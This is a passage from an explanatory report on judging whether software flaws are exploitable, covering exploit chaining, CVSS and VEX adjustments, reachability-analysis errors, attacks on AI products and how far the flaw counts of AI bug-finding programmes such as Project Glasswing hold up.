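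The other version uses a flat array, a plain table that the server searches from the beginning each time. This is slower, but the attacker gains almost nothing from the bit flip. Dullien shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra messages. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords, so an attacker who sends n messages has the following chance of success:

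```
without the bit flip:  at most n / 2³²
with the bit flip:     at most (n + 10,000) / 2³²
```

The flip therefore adds at most about 1 in 430,000 to the attacker's chance of success. The proof assumes that the server was secure before the flip, and that the attacker can't change its code, touch the protected cells or flip a second bit. It also covers only one security rule, that nobody should get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien concludes that such proofs are possible but "supremely difficult" for complex systems, and browsers and operating systems are far more complex than this server.

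### Why failed attempts prove little

A working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable under the conditions in which the exploit ran. Without a proof like Dullien's, failed attempts don't rule out exploitation, because someone else may find another way. Dullien mentions flaws in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server that many experts believed were unexploitable until someone showed otherwise.

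In 2014, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero disclosed a flaw in glibc, a library that most Linux programs use. The flaw caused a single zero byte to be written just past the end of a buffer. People initially doubted that anyone could exploit it, because glibc checks for damage to its own records about memory. Evans (2014), a colleague of Ormandy's, tried to use it against pkexec, a program that runs with root permissions even when an ordinary user starts it.

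Evans chose a 32-bit version of Fedora, one of the main varieties of Linux, to make the task easier, and found that an ordinary user could weaken ASLR before starting pkexec. The same approach failed on Ubuntu, another variety, only by luck, because the length of a folder's name there meant that the stray byte always landed in unused space. On Fedora the byte damaged glibc's records as Evans had hoped, but the program then crashed because it used a value that Evans couldn't control. Several other approaches looked no better. An investigator who gave up at this point could reasonably have reported the bug as harmless.

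A second bug made the exploit possible. pkexec had a memory leak, meaning it failed to release memory it no longer needed. Evans used the leak to fill so much memory with chosen data that the uncontrollable value led to some of that data. The exploit gave an ordinary user root permissions. It failed about one time in eight, but an attacker could run it again within seconds.

Evans wanted the industry to stop "quibbling about whether a given bug might be exploitable or not" and spend the time fixing bugs. The case supports Mozilla's policy of treating certain memory errors as exploitable without waiting for proof. But it doesn't show that most one-byte overflows are exploitable, because Evans picked a favourable target and the same approach failed on Ubuntu.

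An AI agent's failure to exploit a flaw also doesn't prove that the flaw is safe. *CyberBinGym* (2026) examined 22 flaws that at least one of three agents had exploited. One agent succeeded on 20 of them, another on 6 and the third on none, so the third agent's results alone would have suggested that all 22 were safe. Wang and colleagues also saw some agents give up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable.

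Repeated failures by skilled attackers are better, though still limited, evidence. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a defence that combines memory tagging with careful placement of data. Apple's own attackers worked against it from 2020 to 2025 and could not rebuild any of the earlier real-world attacks they tried to adapt, even by substituting new bugs.

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an exploit that worked on a Mac with this defence switched on (Privacy Guides, *First Public Kernel Memory Exploit of on Apple's M5 Chip Found*, 2026). Calif's team built it within a week of finding the bugs, with help from Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview. The data-only attack gave an ordinary user root access. Apple's results are still good evidence that the defence breaks the attacks Apple's team tried, but Calif used different flaws on a different kind of device.

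### Chains of flaws and severity scores

Combining flaws in an exploit is called chaining. Calif's exploit chained two vulnerabilities, and Evans chained the stray byte with a memory leak and a way to weaken ASLR. If an error page on the photo site prints a memory address, an attacker can read it and then use the thumbnail overflow to put the right number in the pointer. On its own, the error page might look harmless, and ASLR might make the overflow very hard to use.

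Project Zero's attack on the Pixel 9 combined the audio decoder flaw with a flaw in a driver, the software that operates a piece of hardware. The decoder flaw let the attacker run code inside the decoder, and the driver flaw let them move from there to the core of the phone's operating system. Project Zero estimated that the decoder exploit took eight person-weeks and a basic version of the driver exploit took three weeks. The team considered this little effort for the control it gave, and noted that two of the phone's mitigations had not protected it as documented.

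Chaining makes it hard to score flaws one at a time. A flaw may get too low a score, or none at all. The memory leak in pkexec would normally be an ordinary bug, since a user who wastes their own computer's memory crosses no security boundary, yet Evans's exploit depended on it. A score can also be too high for a particular device. The Hacker News (2025) gives the CrabbyAVIF overflow a CVSS score of 8.1 out of 10, though nobody could have exploited it on a phone with the standard allocator. Google gave it a CVE number to make sure the fix got priority, and plans to keep treating such flaws as serious until all Android manufacturers have to use that allocator.

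The value of fixing a flaw also depends on which other flaws remain. Suppose a program has four overflows and three flaws that reveal an address, and an attacker needs one of each. If any pair works, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible chains. Fixing one overflow leaves nine, and fixing all three address leaks leaves none. A team that fixes the most severe flaws first might start with the overflows, because each looks more dangerous on its own, and would then need four fixes instead of three to block every chain.

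Attackers can often replace one flaw in a chain with another. Apple says memory-corruption bugs are usually interchangeable, and it designed its defence to interfere early, while the attacker can still do very little. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025) reports criticism that the defence covers only some vulnerabilities, and Apple's reply that breaking a chain early forces attackers to redevelop all of it. Vander Stoep argues that removing large numbers of flaws also makes defences more effective, because attackers with many flaws to choose from can chain them to get round even sound defences.

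## How do permissions and deployment decide whether a flaw can be used?

An attacker can take over a program and profit from it only if six conditions hold in that particular installation:

1. The flawed component is on the machine.
2. The program can run the flawed code under its current settings.
3. An attacker can get input to that code.
4. Real attackers have the access this takes, or can get it.
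5. No mitigation blocks the attack.
6. The program that the attacker takes over has permissions worth having.

The first condition can be hard to check because owners often don't know what they have installed. Most software includes dependencies, which are libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries have dependencies of their own. A photo site may contain the flawed thumbnail program only because a web-publishing package included it.

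The second condition fails if the site has switched thumbnails off. The third fails if the site runs the program once, during installation, to shrink its own logo, because the flawed code runs but a stranger cannot control what it reads.

The fourth condition depends on who the attackers are. An attack may require an employee's password, access to the company's internal network or physical access to the machine. How much protection a password requirement gives depends on who can get one: it is a real barrier if the company issues passwords to 20 accountants, but hardly any if everyone can sign up for a free account. The fifth condition covers the defences described in the previous section and simpler ones, such as a filter that rejects any picture with a length above 4,096.

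The sixth condition matters because an attacker who takes over a program gets that program's permissions and needs another flaw to get more. It matters much less if the attacker only wants to crash the service.

### One flaw in four deployments

The table below shows the same thumbnail program, with its missing length check, deployed in four places, assuming the attacker has an exploit that gets past the memory defences.

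| Deployment | Who can supply a picture | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Offline desktop program | Someone who gets a file onto the computer, for example on a memory stick | Power to alter or delete the owner's files, but no connection for sending them out |
| Internal tool behind a login | Employees, and anyone with a stolen employee password | The pictures the tool stores, and a position inside the company's network |
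| Public upload service in a sandbox, with no credentials | Anyone on the internet | Some computing time |
| Public upload service with administrator rights | Anyone on the internet | The whole server, including every user's pictures and any passwords or keys on it |

The two public services face the same attackers, and the exploit works the same way on both until the attacker takes over the program. In the sandbox, that program can only read the picture the attacker uploaded and write one thumbnail. The program has no credentials, meaning passwords or digital keys that open other systems. On the other server, the program has rights it doesn't need for making thumbnails, so the attacker can copy the user database, switch off the logs and use stored keys to get into the backups.

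Small details of the sandbox can change the result. If the site keeps one copy of the program running to save time, an attacker who controls that copy may be able to read the next visitor's picture. Starting a fresh copy for each upload prevents this.

Internet exposure alone is therefore a poor guide to risk. The sandboxed service is far more exposed than the internal tool, but a successful attack on the tool would probably do more harm.

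### How often do programs use the flawed code?

Researchers have mostly measured the first two conditions, which they can check from a project's code and its list of dependencies. *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies* (2018), a study of open-source libraries, found that developers never deployed 20 per cent of the direct vulnerable dependencies and 22 per cent of those that came in through another dependency.

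The number of packages that rely on a vulnerable one grows quickly when indirect dependencies are included. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023) found that 369,000 package versions in Maven, a large collection of Java packages, directly used a vulnerable package, and many more did so through other packages. The paper calls such counts naive because they show only that a vulnerable package is present.

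In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) ran two popular scanners on 16 open-source projects in four programming languages. The scanners compare a project's components and versions with a database of known vulnerabilities. They raised 113 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 9 of them after inspecting the code by hand.

Ten of the false alerts concerned activesupport, a large Ruby library for building web applications. The project used a small part of it and never loaded the flawed modules. A simpler test, which kept an alert only if the project used the flawed function, reduced the 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine real ones. An automatic version, run on 12 projects written in Go, kept 31 of 121 alerts. Zhou and colleagues chose Go because its vulnerability database lists the affected functions in a form software can read, which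 most databases don't.

The result may not apply to large commercial systems, because the sample had only sixteen projects and most of them had a typical number of alerts for their language. Confirming an alert by hand also doesn't establish that an attacker could supply the necessary input, so the share of alerts that meet all six conditions could be even lower.

A flaw in a package can also be exploitable in some projects that use the package but not in others. *SōjiTantei* (Chinthanet, Gaikovina Kula and colleagues, 2021) examined 780 JavaScript projects that depended on packages with known flaws, covering 78 vulnerabilities. For 68 of the vulnerabilities, its tool found at least one project that didn't reach the flawed code. This doesn't show how many of the 780 projects were safe.

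### When “unreachable” code runs

Tools that test for reachability usually build a call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others. They follow the calls from the program's starting point and treat any function they don't arrive at as unreachable.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested such verdicts by running two Python programs and recording which functions ran. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the call graph had marked 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those 123 ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable ran. More of the verdicts could be wrong, since functions that didn't run in these tests might run in other circumstances.

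A few missing links in the graph caused many of the errors. Python programs often decide while running which function to call, for example by picking one from a list, and the tool may record no link for that call. Everything beyond the missing link then looks unreachable. Adding four links to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The tool had also marked five security warnings in asciinema as unreachable, though all five were in functions that ran.

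These error rates don't describe Python programs in general. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose the two programs because the tool's call graphs disagreed with ones made by hand. Earlier studies they review found that call graphs missed very different shares of the code that ran. In one, a typical call graph for a Java program missed about 12 per cent of what ran, while in another, tools for Android missed 61 per cent of the methods that ran.

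Some tools report when they can't tell whether a vulnerability is reachable. *FIKA* (2026) includes results from the commercial tool Semgrep on seven parts of two Java projects. Semgrep classed 27 vulnerabilities as reachable and left 95 undetermined, counting a vulnerability once for each part it appeared in. An "unknown" is safer than a wrong "no", but someone still has to check it.

Even a perfect call graph would show only whether the second condition is met. *DEPTEX* (2026), a paper on monitoring open-source dependencies, criticises yes-or-no verdicts for treating a flaw in an offline script as being as urgent as one in a public service.

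### Declaring a product “not affected”

A supplier usually knows better than its customers whether a product uses a flawed library function. It can tell them in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable notice about one vulnerability in one product. The notice gives the product's status as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, lists five reasons a supplier can give for “not affected”:

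| Reason | What the supplier asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't contain the component | A product with no Java code can't contain a flaw in the Java library Log4j |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but without the flawed code | The compiler removed the function |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product never runs the flawed code | A program uses OpenSSL only to generate random numbers, so it never runs the heartbeat code behind Heartbleed |
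| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The code may run, but an attacker can't influence it without another vulnerability | A logging function runs only during installation |
| Inline mitigations already exist | An attacker can influence the code, but a built-in protection stops the attack | An earlier part of the product cleans the input |

A supplier can give the last reason only if attackers cannot bypass the protection and users cannot switch it off. The supplier can use it for a device with a fixed built-in firewall, but not just because many customers have a firewall of their own.

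The five reasons cover the first three conditions and part of the fifth. They leave out whether attackers can get the access they need and what permissions the program has, because those usually depend on the customer.

The fourth reason is the weakest because a second vulnerability could make the first one usable. Attackers often chain flaws this way, as the previous section described. CISA acknowledges that attackers use chains but excludes chains involving future or unknown flaws from the guidance.

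A VEX statement is also only the supplier's claim. Zhou and colleagues point out that the format records a verdict but doesn't verify it, and shifts the work of reaching it from the customer to the supplier. Suppliers may not do that work, because issuing the information is a business decision for most of them, according to CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023). Some do publish it. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* page explains how the company uses these reasons for its hardened images, which are ready-made software packages.

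### Adjusting a severity score

CVSS, the standard severity score, has a way to include the customer's side. The version 3.1 specification from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, divides the score's inputs into groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself under a reasonable worst case. Environmental metrics let an owner replace those values with ones that fit their own installation. (A further group covers changes over time, such as the release of a fix.)

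Suppose the thumbnail program comes inside a photo server that runs with full rights over its machine. The vendor assumes that anyone on the internet can send it a picture. One customer has set the server up so that only administrators of the photo software, sitting at the machine, can add pictures. They control the software but not the machine, so they would still gain something from an attack. The two situations give these values:

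| Metric | Vendor's base value | This customer's value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: 0.85 | Local: 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Low: 0.77 | Low: 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None: 0.85 | High: 0.27 |
| User interaction | None: 0.85 | None: 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability impact | High: 0.56 each | High: 0.56 each |

When the damage stays under the same security authority as the flawed component, the score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The impact part is the same for both:

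```
impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87
```

The exploitability part multiplies the first four values in the table by a constant:

```
vendor:    8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
customer:  8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80

vendor's base score:             5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76  →  9.8
customer's environmental score:  5.87 + 0.80 = 6.67  →  6.7
```

The rating falls from Critical to Medium. Exploitability drops by about four-fifths, but the score drops by less than a third because CVSS adds exploitability and impact together. The simple risk formula in the first section multiplies likelihood by harm, so its result would fall much further. With all three impacts at High, even the hardest kind of attack in the CVSS table still scores 6.0, although it needs physical access, high privileges, careful preparation and a victim's help.

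Reducing permissions changes the impact part of the score instead. In FIRST's example, a service has administrator rights by default, but one organisation runs it with reduced rights, so its analyst could lower all three impacts from High to Low. For the photo server, that change alone would cut the score from 9.8 to 7.3. Combined with the restricted access above, it would cut the score to 4.2.

Few people see these adjusted scores because vendors and public databases, which don't know how each customer has set up the product, typically publish only base scores. NVD, the US vulnerability database, warns on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that “CVSS is not a measure of risk”.

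The formula's constants have no published derivation. FIRST's experts assigned severity levels to a set of real vulnerabilities, and contractors then found an equation that roughly reproduced their judgements. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to rank 66 common combinations of base values. The published scores differed from the nearest set of scores consistent with those rankings by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The equation therefore closely matches its maintainers' opinion, but the study didn't test whether that opinion predicts attacks or losses, and it left out the environmental formula.

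### What changed in CVSS 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) separates some conditions that version 3.1 had combined. Attack complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to get round, such as address randomisation. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that are not security measures, such as two operations having to happen in the right order. The user interaction metric now distinguishes a victim who only opens a web page from one who has to import a file or dismiss a warning.

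Version 4.0 also drops the scope metric, which recorded whether an attack reached beyond the flawed component's security authority. Analysts now rate the harm to the vulnerable system and the harm to other systems separately. For the photo server with administrator rights, the first rating would cover the server and the second the backups its stored keys open. An owner can also record a danger to human safety in the environmental metrics.

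CVSS scores now carry labels that show which metrics they include. CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, CVSS-BE adds the environment, and CVSS-BTE adds the environment and current threats. If nobody fills in the threat value, the calculation assumes that attackers are already using the flaw. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, adds that version 4.0 removed two of the old time-related metrics because many scores had been too high.

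Restricting access lowers a flaw's severity score only modestly. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* scores a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device at 9.3, or 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall. Adding a system that recognises and blocks the attack lowers the score to 7.7.

### When the context changes

All these adjustments assume that the installation stays as the owner described it. An administrator may open a port for a test and forget to close it, or a software update may switch thumbnails back on. The documentation for DevGuard, a tool for managing vulnerabilities, warns that if someone removes a mitigation, the VEX reason based on it “silently becomes false”. The owner's records may also be wrong from the start. FIRST concedes that a typical inventory of machines and settings is far from accurate, although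 it considers some data better than none. It recommends that owners confirm a defence works before lowering a score because of it.

Attackers can also change the context themselves. Suppose a company has 400 employees who can log in to the internal thumbnail tool, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing their password to a thief in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that a thief gets at least one password is:

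```
1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent
```

The numbers are invented, but they show why "internal only" can be weak protection in a large organisation. An attacker who has broken into any machine on the network may be able to reach the tool as easily as an employee can. Security teams use the term "lateral movement" for going from one compromised machine to others.

The objection is stronger against conditions that concern access than against limits on the program itself. An attacker who is already inside the network still gains little from a sandboxed program with no credentials, and nobody can exploit a component that isn't there. Fixing the flaw is even better, because the fix works no matter who gets in or how the settings change. Context is therefore a better guide to which flaws to fix first than a reason to leave one unfixed indefinitely, and the owner has to check it again whenever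 the system changes.

Context can also make a flaw worse than its published description suggests. FIRST gives the example of a function that normally requires high privileges but is available to everyone at an organisation that grants administrator rights without a login. An owner who uses environmental metrics only to lower scores will miss such cases.

### AI products with broad permissions

A thumbnail program can do its job with almost no permissions, but many AI products can't. An AI agent that answers customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds needs access to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system. Its owner often stores the keys to all three where the agent's software can read them, so a flaw in that software may expose all the keys at once.

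Attackers have begun to use such flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 28 vulnerabilities in AI products among the 495 that the firm newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. The products included tools for building models, gateways that pass requests to AI services, and software for running agents. The count covers flaws in AI products regardless of who or what found them, so it doesn't measure how many AI discovered. It also doesn't show that AI products are more dangerous than other software, because VulnCheck doesn't compare the number of flaws with the number of installations.

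VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines as decoys. On these machines, it recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 flaws. Some attackers broke in through either of two vulnerabilities in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. Once inside, they collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, and tried to move on to other machines.

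Stolen keys extend the damage beyond the flawed program. Even after the owner repairs LangFlow and wipes the server, a thief who has copied a key can keep using it elsewhere until the owner cancels it. If another stolen key opens a customer database, the resulting loss may be greater than the bill for the AI service.

Owners can limit what an attacker could do with a hijacked AI product before anyone finds a way into it. The email agent could have a key that gives it access to only one customer's orders at a time. The payment system could enforce a refund limit, with a person approving anything larger. These measures apply established secure-design practices, which had the best evidence behind them when Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed responses to AI bug-finding, while defences built on language models had the least.

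## What do AI bug-finders report, and how much of it holds up?

Published totals of AI-found flaws can include anything from a model's guess about a piece of code to a vulnerability that a maintainer has confirmed. The meaning of a total therefore depends on how the system works and how far its findings had been verified when they were counted.

### From source code to report

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of publicly available models to look for flaws in operating systems, device software and web applications. The agents study the target, choose which parts and kinds of mistake to focus on, propose specific flaws, and then test each one. Large bug-finding programmes also remove duplicates and rate severity. The table below applies these steps to the thumbnail program.

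| Stage | What the agent or reviewer does | Errors this can remove | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing code | Starts with the code that reads strangers' pictures | Time spent on code that no outsider can reach | A wrong guess about how people deploy the program |
| Forming a hypothesis | Traces `n` back to the file and finds no length check | Few, since this stage produces the candidates | A check elsewhere that the agent overlooked |
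| Building and running an input | Gives a 5,000-byte picture to the sanitizer version | Flaws that don't exist | Crashes that happen only in an unrealistic test |
| Removing duplicates | Compares the crash with earlier ones | Several reports of the same missing check | One bug that crashes the program in different places |
| Rating severity | Estimates what an attacker could gain | Trivial findings at the top of the list | A worst case that real defences would prevent |
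| Review and report | Repeats the test and writes to the maintainers | Mistakes by the agent | Disagreement about the security boundary |

An agent can form a hypothesis from information that a fuzzer ignores, such as programmers' comments. Bajaj and colleagues give the example of a function that receives several network messages at once in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment in the code, the function should reuse an existing memory structure if it is large enough. But the comparison was the wrong way round, so the function reused the structure when it was too small, and an ordinary program could exploit this to overwrite memory. The bug was in macOS from September 2023 until Apple fixed it in March 2026. A fuzzer would have had trouble finding it because it would have had to vary both the size of the buffers and the messages arriving over the network.

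Testing suspected flaws by running an input removes many false ones. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 flaws, of which 50 are real. If it reports them all, 5 per cent of its reports are valid. If it reports only those that pass a crash test, and the test accepts 45 of the real flaws and 10 of the others, 45 of its 55 reports are valid, or 82 per cent. The test also discards five real flaws without anyone noticing. Testing can therefore greatly increase the share of valid reports even if the model is no better at reading code.

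### What a crash test can't establish

A crash doesn't show that an attacker could use the flaw. The agent may have written a small test program that calls the thumbnail code directly with a length of 5,000, while the real website rejects such pictures before they reach that code. A crash also doesn't show whether the bug is new. Apple publishes XNU's source code later than the software itself, so some of the bugs that Bajaj and colleagues found were already fixed in Apple's products.

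A flaw may be real even if a test for it doesn't produce a crash. Bajaj and colleagues found a bug in the Linux kernel's networking code that appears only when two operations overlap with precise timing. It had gone undetected through more than four years of fuzzing and code review. After a fuzzer produced a crash, an agent guessed the cause, then failed many times over several hours before reproducing the crash.

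Logic flaws usually don't crash anything, so the agent needs a different test, such as trying to fetch another user's picture from the photo site. A second agent can review a finding, although it may repeat the first agent's misunderstanding of what the program is supposed to allow.

Even confirmed crashes can take a long time to appear in public records. Bajaj and colleagues found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, and just over 20 of the bugs had CVE numbers when they wrote. The researchers were still reporting the others, so the missing CVE numbers don't mean those were false alarms.

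### Project Glasswing from finding to publication

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without adding to Anthropic's public record. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by October, far more than the open-source work had produced.

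The first five figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Garrity of VulnCheck reported the number of CVE records two months later.

| What was counted | Number | Why it is smaller than the number above |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 23,019 | |
| Findings that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | Severity judgement |
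| Those that people had assessed | 1,752 | Sampling, since reviewers hadn't reached the rest |
| Those that proved real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) | Errors by the model |
| Those that reviewers also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) | Severity judgement |
| Published CVE records by late July | 126 | Mostly delay and publication policy |

Reviewers had rejected only 165 findings as false. Another 493 were real but less severe than the model had estimated. Most of the difference between 23,019 and 1,094 is findings the model rated medium or low (16,817) and findings still awaiting assessment (4,450).

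However, some of the 23,019 findings were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic later called such findings "candidates", which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes or hypotheses that Anthropic's models produce before anyone checks them. The 90.6 per cent rate covers only findings that the model rated high or critical, so it doesn't apply to the whole total.

Anthropic used the 62.4 per cent rate to estimate that the 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The estimate is sound if the unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones. But Anthropic doesn't describe the 1,752 assessed findings as a random sample, and if reviewers began with the clearest cases, the rest will have a lower rate.

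### Why there were only 126 CVE records

Most of the 23,019 findings had never reached a maintainer, so the low number of CVE records (126, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the findings) does not show that nearly all the findings were worthless. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted 1,596 reports sent by early June, or 6.9 per cent of the findings. People had checked 467 of these before Anthropic sent them. Anthropic sent the other 1,129 unchecked because maintainers had asked for them that way.

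Checking a flaw takes time because Anthropic or an outside security firm has to reproduce it, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Once a maintainer has a report, Anthropic normally keeps the details private for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix. The details of many flaws it reported in May could therefore still have been private in late July.

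Some vulnerabilities never get a CVE record. Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some release a fix without one. Others publish a GitHub Security Advisory, an entry in the code-hosting site's own database, which may not have a CVE number. By 2 November, the programme's findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Some findings had both, and at least four had two CVE numbers each.

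The 126 records are also not a subset of the 1,094 confirmed high- or critical-severity findings, because medium- and low-severity findings can receive CVE numbers, as can findings that Anthropic sends out unchecked.

Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send all its findings to maintainers at its pace so far, but acknowledged that checking might rule many of them out. Between late May and early November, Anthropic added nearly 15,000 candidates but sent maintainers only about 3,500 reports, so the number of unreported candidates rose from about 21,400 to 32,900.

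### What counts as a valid finding

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings and judged 6,009 of them real, or 94.2 per cent. The figure in May was 90.6 per cent, but the rise isn't necessarily an improvement, because the newer figure covers findings of every severity.

The firms count a finding as real even if someone has already reported the bug. They also count bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the bug is outside the project's threat model or in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Many maintainers would call these ordinary bugs. Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts because it learns a maintainer's view only after sending the report. It recommends treating the rate as just one indicator of impact, and considers the number of fixes more reliable, though slower to appear.

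Of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent to maintainers by November, 3,225 had not been through this review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. The 94.2 per cent rate is weak evidence of how many of them are valid.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the rate because Anthropic had also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's criticisms with Anthropic's figures and concluded that some were justified and others rested on a misreading. The duplicate and withdrawal counts don't show that the firms' verdicts were wrong. By Anthropic's definitions, a duplicate is a second entry for the same bug, which may be real. Anthropic may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, the bug was already known, or an edit created a new entry.

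Duplicates are a bigger problem for the totals. They made up about 23 per cent of the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's figure is only 4.4 per cent because it counts duplicates as a share of all 37,966 candidates, but Anthropic labels duplicates only in the ledger. The remaining candidates probably include thousands more.

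Such duplicates are easy to create. A picture with a length of 5,000 may crash the thumbnail program in one function, while a length of 90,000 crashes it in another. An agent that compares only the crash locations will count two bugs, although both crashes come from the same missing check. In November, Anthropic lowered its published number of reports to maintainers after discovering that many duplicated its other findings.

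### Why validity rates range from 5 to 97 per cent

Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports confirmed as valid ranged from about 5 per cent at curl in 2025 to 97 per cent at wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, though the two sets of reports were very different.

curl's figure covers the reports the project received that year, whoever sent them. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in 2025 that most were invalid, at a time when many open-source projects were receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. The 5 per cent therefore measures what people chose to send to curl, and isn't the accuracy of any particular AI system. By October 2026, Stenberg was describing a high volume of high-quality reports. Better models probably contributed to this change, but curl had also ended its cash rewards in January, which removed one reason for sending in weak reports.

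The company XBOW sent reports from its AI agent to bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. By June 2025 the programmes had closed 886 of the reports and judged 72 per cent of those genuine. XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them, so this figure reflects the accuracy of the agent and its reviewers together. Another 174 reports were still open, so the final share could range from 60 per cent, if the programmes rejected them all, to 77 per cent, if they accepted them all.

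wolfSSL's 97 per cent comes from its own post about an Anthropic security initiative, and it concerns a single project. Several of the wolfSSL flaws on Anthropic's dashboard let an attacker forge a signature or certificate, so there was little room to argue about whether they were security bugs.

The results at curl were much worse, even for reports from Anthropic's models. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of five findings from Mythos, three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. VulnCheck later found that curl had decided 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner did not describe vulnerabilities, so at most 44 per cent were valid by curl's standards. Some of the rejected reports may still describe real bugs, because curl excludes many crashes that other projects would count.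 Both samples are small, but they show that a high average share of valid reports across hundreds of projects doesn't guarantee a high share at any one of them.

The wider survey by Lbath and colleagues supports the view that the best systems have become accurate. They count about nine correct results in ten as expert performance, and conclude that agents had reached this level at finding and validating flaws without human help by August 2025. Models that anyone can download reached it in October 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro, one such model, reported flaws in a company's code and 94.5 per cent of its reports proved correct.

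The survey records the best documented performance, which may be far from the quality of the reports a typical maintainer receives. Many of the results come from the organisations that built the systems. Validity rates also don't show how many flaws a system misses, because nobody knows how many there are in real software. An agent that reports only its ten most obvious findings could have a perfect validity rate and still miss hundreds of other flaws.

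### Are AI-found flaws more severe?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) argues that AI is changing the types of vulnerabilities people discover. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 50 per cent of the flaws Google identified as probably AI-found allowed remote code execution, compared with 26 per cent of other CVE records. Remote code execution lets an attacker run code of their choice on someone else's machine from a distance.

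Lbath and colleagues found no such gap in severity scores. They identified about 2,600 CVE records that name an AI system as the finder. Throughout 2026, these records were about as likely to have a CVSS score of 7 or more (High or Critical) as other records from the same CVE-issuing organisations. At curl, Stenberg sees mostly low- and medium-severity flaws.

These observations are compatible because remote code execution is one possible result of an attack, while a CVSS score also reflects how difficult the attack is and what other harm it could do. Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw in the Exim mail server as medium, even though the finding's title mentions code execution. It lists a wolfSSL flaw that lets an attacker forge certificates as critical, although forging a certificate doesn't run code on the victim's machine.

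The studies also used different comparison groups. Google compared AI-found flaws with all others, whereas Lbath and colleagues compared them with flaws from the same issuers. The invented figures below show how that difference could produce a gap in one study but not the other, even if both measured remote code execution (RCE).

| Issuer | AI-found flaws | Of which allow RCE | Other flaws | Of which allow RCE |
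|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server software | 100 | 50 (50%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Website plug-ins | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1,600 | 160 (10%) |
| Both together | 110 | 51 (46%) | 2,000 | 360 (18%) |

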